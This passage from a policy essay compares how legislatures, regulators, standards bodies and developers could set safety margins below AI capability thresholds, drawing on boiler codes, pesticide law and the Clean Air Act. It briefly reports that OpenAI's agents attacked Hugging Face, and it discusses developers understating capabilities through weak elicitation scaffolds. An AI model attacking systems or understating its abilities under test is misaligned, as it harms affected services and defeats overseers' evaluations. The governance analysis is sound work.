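Early caution also had little downside for boilers. In the example above, a factor of 5 requires a wall 43% thicker than a factor of 3.5 does, but the heavier boiler still works. An AI regulator can reasonably start with a similarly cautious number only where an alert leads to closer testing rather than blocking a release.

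## Who should set the size of a margin?

Engineers on a private society's committees set the factor of safety for boilers, and US states then wrote parts of the society's code into law. A legislature that wants a margin for AI could copy that arrangement. It could also write the number into the statute, require an adequate margin and let a regulator choose the number, or require each developer to publish its own number and submit to audits. US law has used a statutory number for pesticides in food since 1996 and a number chosen by a regulator for air pollution since 1970, and both have led to lawsuits.

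### Rules and principles

Lawmakers set a speed limit in advance, whereas a duty to drive carefully leaves a court to decide, after a crash, what careful driving would have been. In "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that this timing is the main difference between rules, such as speed limits, and open-ended duties. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they are worthwhile when the law covers something people do often.

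Kaplow called the open-ended kind a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls it a principle, which avoids confusion with technical standards such as the boiler code.

An AI margin is a poor candidate for a rule by Kaplow's test. A speed limit covers millions of trips a day, while a margin might cover 5 to 15 companies and the few models each releases in a year, all of them different. But a court can't usefully decide after a catastrophe what margin was adequate, so somebody has to set a number before release, even if the statute contains none.

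Schuett and colleagues ask how specific a requirement should be at most, and then who should make it specific. A principle is better when the risks are poorly understood or it is unclear which behaviour would reduce them. Rules are better when companies need legal certainty or when their interests diverge from the public's, though close oversight can substitute for a rule in the second case. Whoever has the expertise, the information, the right incentives and the ability to update quickly should fill in the details.

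Applying this to capability thresholds in 2024, they concluded that the requirement should stay abstract for the time being at every level, from the statute to voluntary standards. Experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which abilities, and most of the expertise was inside the companies. Regulators should therefore oversee the policies that developers write for themselves, build their own capacity quickly, and probably move towards rules over time.

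Schuett and colleagues thought developers were best placed to elicit a model's abilities, because they know which techniques work on their own models. That premise looks weaker now. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 fits it, but METR elicited much more from Claude than Anthropic did, and outside researchers raised one of Meta's hacking scores from 5% to 100%. Developers may be the most skilled at elicitation but have the least reason to use that skill. By the paper's own criteria, this is a reason for more specific requirements or much closer oversight.

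Regulation does not always move from principles to rules. US nuclear regulators started with specific rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had burdened plants without preventing accidents such as Three Mile Island. Those regulators began with more expertise than the industry because the US military had developed the technology, an advantage AI regulators lack.

### A number in the statute: pesticides

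The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pesticide residues in food. Suppose the highest dose that caused no harm in animal studies was 10 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. By its own practice, the EPA normally divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which leaves 0.1 milligrams. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress required "an additional tenfold margin of safety" for infants and children, which lowers the figure to 0.01. The EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for them.

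Congress chose this design after a bad experience with a rigid rule. The Delaney Clause of 1958 was meant to keep cancer-causing substances out of processed food. When the EPA tried in 1988 to ease restrictions on several pesticides that posed a negligible cancer risk, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and the court ruled that only Congress could change the clause. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection* describes the 1996 law as a compromise between public concern for children and industry's complaints about the clause's inflexibility.

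Only Congress can change the tenfold factor, but the EPA can depart from it in a decision on a single pesticide. Any person may object to that decision within 60 days, ask for a hearing, and then challenge the agency's answer in court. States can also petition the EPA, as New York, California, Connecticut and Massachusetts did in December 2004, when they asked it to apply the factor to five pesticides. The EPA denied the petition in part in August 2006, in *Alachlor, Chlorothalonil, Methomyl, Metribuzin, Thiodicarb; Order Denying Petition To Revoke Tolerances*.

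The law binds both food companies and the EPA. A food company breaks the law if it ships food with residues that no tolerance covers. The EPA breaks it if it departs from the factor of ten without an adequate explanation. Courts have enforced that duty, but EPA's *Acetamiprid, Mepiquat; Order Denying NRDC's Objections on Remand* (2010) shows how slow the process can be. The agency rejected NRDC's objections to two pesticides in August 2005. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 2008 because the agency had not given enough information about why it had abandoned the factor. In August 2010, five years after the first rejection, the EPA rejected the objections again. It still did not provide that information, on the ground that the issue was by then moot or would not have changed the result.

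NRDC did better in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, where another appeals court in 2011 struck down part of a pesticide order because the agency had not given the required explanation. The same court ruled that the agency did not have to keep the factor until it had finished a separate screening programme for chemicals that disrupt hormones, as long as it had reliable data.

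The EPA has departed from the tenfold default more often than it has applied it. In *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, Naidenko (2020) reviewed 59 of the agency's risk assessments from 2011 to 2019. Excluding organophosphates, a group of insecticides that can damage the nervous system, the EPA had applied some extra factor in 4 of 31 assessments of short-term exposure through food and 5 of 41 of long-term exposure. A congressional watchdog had found that the agency used the full tenfold factor in 22% of its decisions between 1996 and 2012.

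Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for tighter limits, calls this a missed opportunity. The rates alone don't prove it. Where the agency kept an extra factor, it was usually because the data had gaps, such as a study that found no harmless dose, which is how Congress meant the exception to work. Two cases are harder to defend. EPA scientists recommended a tenfold factor for the fungicide tebuconazole in 1998, but ten years later the agency cut it to threefold based on an unpublished analysis. In 2015 the agency also proposed the full tenfold factor for organophosphates as a group, and 11 of the 12 with a listed factor in Naidenko's table have it. The exception is chlorpyrifos, the most heavily used organophosphate, for which the agency reversed itself in 2017.

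### A regulator's number: clean air

The Clean Air Act instructs the EPA to set national limits on common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", but gives no number for the margin. As Justice Scalia described the procedure in the Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the agency identifies the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lowers it to provide an adequate margin, and sets the limit there. The highest tolerable concentration corresponds to a red line, and the limit to an alert threshold.

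The EPA must review each limit every five years and revise it as appropriate. When it revised the limits on ozone and fine particles in July 1997, trucking associations, other companies and the states of Michigan, Ohio and West Virginia sued. A lower court agreed with them that the agency had no intelligible way of deciding "how much is too much", and that Congress had therefore in effect given the agency its power to legislate.

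The Supreme Court disagreed, and held that Congress doesn't have to supply a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. It was enough that the statute required the EPA to choose a limit no higher or lower than necessary to protect health. Science alone could not have set that limit, because ozone and particles do some harm at any concentration above zero. A model's usefulness to an attacker also rises by degrees. Under the Court's 2001 reasoning, Congress could probably require an adequate margin below a capability threshold and let an agency set its size, as long as the statute gave substantial guidance about the danger.

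The Court also held that the EPA may not consider the cost of meeting the limits. If an AI statute copied the phrase and judges read it the same way, a regulator could not weigh the cost of a false alarm against the cost of a miss, which is how the margin is set under the cost rule. The Court relied partly on other provisions of the Act that mention cost expressly, so judges might read an AI statute differently, but a drafter who wants regulators to weigh these costs should say so in the statute. The Clean Air Act lets states consider costs later, when they decide which sources must cut their emissions. An AI law could similarly set the alert threshold without regard to cost and consider cost when choosing what the alert triggers.

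The national limit on air pollution applies to the air in an area, not to any single factory. An area that exceeds the limit falls under additional restrictions, and the state has to plan how to comply. An AI regulator would have an easier job, because each test score belongs to one company's model.

### A standards body's text

In Europe, a company that follows a technical standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to have complied with the law. Two European standardisation committees, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards for AI. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that the process can take years, too long for the AI Act's timetable, so the code of practice is being used in the meantime.

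A committee can be slow to change a margin because enough members must agree. Outsiders have few ways to challenge the result. Soder and Prović note that standards bodies usually allow limited public input and that participation fees can exclude smaller organisations. A regulator can check the committee by keeping the power to decide whether following its standard counts as following the law. Schuett and colleagues think a regulator should hesitate to delegate at all to a body that industry dominates and whose work the regulator cannot take back.

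Whether departing from a standard breaks the law depends on how the law adopts it. If a statute makes the standard compulsory, as many states have done with parts of the boiler code, departing from it is a breach. Where European law instead presumes that a company following the standard complies, a company may depart from it but must prove compliance some other way.

The EU code came from a broader process than a standards committee's. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. Their participation made the text more legitimate, but Measure 4.1 requires only an "appropriate" margin, without giving a number.

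### A developer's own number

The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy is the clearest case of a margin that a developer chose and published. When Anthropic dropped it, nobody outside the company could veto the change, and no independent auditor had checked the buffer.

California's SB 53 now gives such documents some legal force. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow its own framework. A breach therefore depends on what the company wrote. A company that promised a sixfold margin and kept a fourfold one could be penalized, but a breach would be very hard to prove if the framework said only "sufficiently far".

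Unlike disclosure alone, an audit can check a margin against the company's own retesting record. But an audit is less useful the more the auditor depends on the company. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office reposted, the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An auditor who needs free credits from a company can't push it very hard. If every developer paid a fee into a common fund for audits, auditors would depend less on the companies they inspect.

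### What existing AI bodies can decide

In October 2026 several bodies have some say over AI testing, but few can make a company keep a margin.

| Body | What it can decide about a margin | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | whether a margin is "appropriate", and guidance on its size | signatories of the code |
| CEN and CENELEC | a number or method in a future standard | nobody, though followers could gain a presumption of compliance |
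| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | test methods and recommended practice | nobody |
| California's Government Operations Agency | which organisations qualify to verify AI models, and by what criteria | organisations that want the designation |
| Designated verification organisations | the metrics and methods of their own assessments | developers that choose to use them |
| Signatories of the White House accord | their own internal controls | nobody, in law |

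The AI Office is in the strongest position to set a margin because it can fine a company, though the company can contest the fine in the EU's courts. If a developer has not signed the code, however, the Office can rely only on the AI Act's general duties to assess and reduce risk, and the Act does not mention a margin below a capability threshold. The Office would have to argue that any competent risk assessment must include one.

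The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the standards agency NIST. Soder and Prović write that it tests models for risks to national security and spreads good practice that companies may adopt. Its official mission is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", so it seems unlikely to recommend a wide margin.

California's SB 813 changed substantially before it became law on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a tracker page, shows the successive versions. In 2025, the bill would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify models, and a developer sued over an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model was certified. A private certifier's margin would therefore have carried weight in court, and developers would have had a reason to look for the certifier with the narrowest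 margin. Later drafts dropped the presumption and created a state commission, which in one version would have written standards for assessing models. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source.

The final law has neither the presumption nor the commission. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must set up the process for designating "independent verification organizations" and convene working groups to help identify standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It addresses who audits, not how wide a margin the auditor should accept.

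These laws could still produce a margin indirectly, through SB 53's duty to explain how a framework incorporates industry standards. If the working groups identified a method for setting margins and enough of the industry adopted it, the duty would cover that method, but a developer could comply by explaining that it had considered the method and decided against it.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (September 2026), in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so each company could drop a margin adopted under it at any time.

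### Fast tests, slow procedures

Models can reach the top of a test's range within months, and every legal procedure for changing a number takes longer. The last column below shows how many times the length of task that models can complete would double in each interval, assuming it doubles every four months.

| Procedure | Time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the Delaney Clause, from the EPA's attempt to ease it | 8 years | 24 |
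| Required review of a clean-air limit | 5 years | 15 |
| New edition of the boiler code | 2 years | 6 |
| Suggested review of the EU code | about 2 years | 6 |
| SB 813, from enactment to its deadline | 16 months | 4 |
| Life of Anthropic's sixfold buffer | 13 months | 3 |

Although 24 doublings is not a forecast, a score on a named test would clearly be useless long before Congress or the EPA replaced it, and probably before a standards committee did. Lawsuits add to the delay. The Supreme Court didn't rule on the 1997 air limits until February 2001, and it then sent the plan for carrying out the ozone limit back to the agency.

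The pesticide factor has survived since 1996 because Congress did not tie it to a particular study. The EPA finds a starting dose from whatever toxicity studies exist and divides it by ten. A statute can take the same approach to AI by setting how cautious the margin must be, for example wide enough to cover 95% of the gains found by retesting past models. The regulator would choose the tests and replace any that became too easy for new models. Congress would then need to act only to change the 95% figure.

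### Who can resist pressure

Developers have already changed their own numbers, and some of the changes were probably right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a change corrected a mistake or just suited the company. Each of the other arrangements moves the decision further from the company, but none removes the pressure on whoever makes it. Industry helped lower the safety factor for boilers in 1999 because foreign competitors were using thinner walls. A regulator answers to politicians, and the 2017 reversal on chlorpyrifos shows how one decision can undo a default margin for the product where it matters most.

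The best argument for putting a number in the statute is that a company under commercial pressure can't amend an act of Congress, and an official who wants to relax the margin has to do it in public. Developers and their competitors also know the requirement in advance. An inspector can check a number without first arguing about what "adequate" means, and judges can enforce it without becoming experts on AI testing.

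The first argument against having legislators set the margin is that the evidence is unsettled. Measured gains range from zero to 95 points, and researchers can't agree on a unit. A legislature that had copied Anthropic's 2023 red line would have been stuck with it, as the EPA was stuck with the Delaney Clause. Precise rules also encourage gaming. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met the emissions limits in the official test and broke them on the road. A developer can similarly understate a model's capabilities by testing it with a weak scaffold.

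Most people who have made proposals accept that second case, at least for now. Schuett and colleagues want to start with principles under close supervision. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have had developers name their own figures before testing, with guidance from a state office. Anthropic has suggested that third parties should govern all the leading developers, and Fathom and McNerney want independent verifiers. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter left numbers to later guidance. Papadatos wants future rules to work towards numerical limits on risk, and a margin could be set against those limits. None of these proposals would set the margin's width in statute.

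### A default that evidence can displace

The 1996 pesticide law avoids much of this dispute. Congress set a cautious default margin and allowed changes based on evidence, so nobody could get a narrower margin by arguing that the risks were unknown.

A similar rule for AI might require an alert threshold 25 points below the red line on the regulator's chosen hacking test, unless the developer showed that a different margin would be safe. If the red line were 60%, a company with no retesting record would have an alert threshold of 35%. Another company might show that 95% of the gains found by retesting its earlier models were below 12 points, and get a threshold of 48%. The regulator would have to publish its reasons each time. It could also widen the margin, as the EPA can with pesticides, and open release would be an obvious reason to do so.

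How much the default matters then depends largely on what counts as reliable data. If the regulator required 59 retested models, the number needed for a reliable estimate of the 95th percentile, no developer could qualify alone and the default would be a fixed rule. If it accepted an unpublished analysis, as the EPA did for tebuconazole, the default would soon have little effect. A statute could set the minimum evidence as well as the default margin, for instance by requiring that an outside team run the retests and that other experts be able to see the results.

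Passing should also be cheap for developers who accept the default margin. The EPA starts by assuming that farmers have treated an entire crop and that all of it carries the largest residue allowed. If the pesticide looks safe even then, the agency ends its assessment, and nobody pays for better data. Developers of weak AI models could pass the same way, with a basic test and the full margin.

The right to object would need the most adaptation. Anyone can contest a pesticide tolerance because the EPA publishes the reasoning behind it. The details of AI margins go mostly to regulators in confidence, and publishing some of the tests would help attackers. A regulator could instead give vetted outside experts access to the evidence and the right to object.

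Timing is also a problem. Developers would resent a sixty-day objection period, which is half of a four-month doubling time, but it would be workable for a closed model because the company could release the model and tighten its safeguards if an objection succeeded. For an open-weight model, objections would have to come before release, because a court that took three years to find the explanation inadequate, as happened with NRDC's two pesticides, could do nothing about copies already downloaded.
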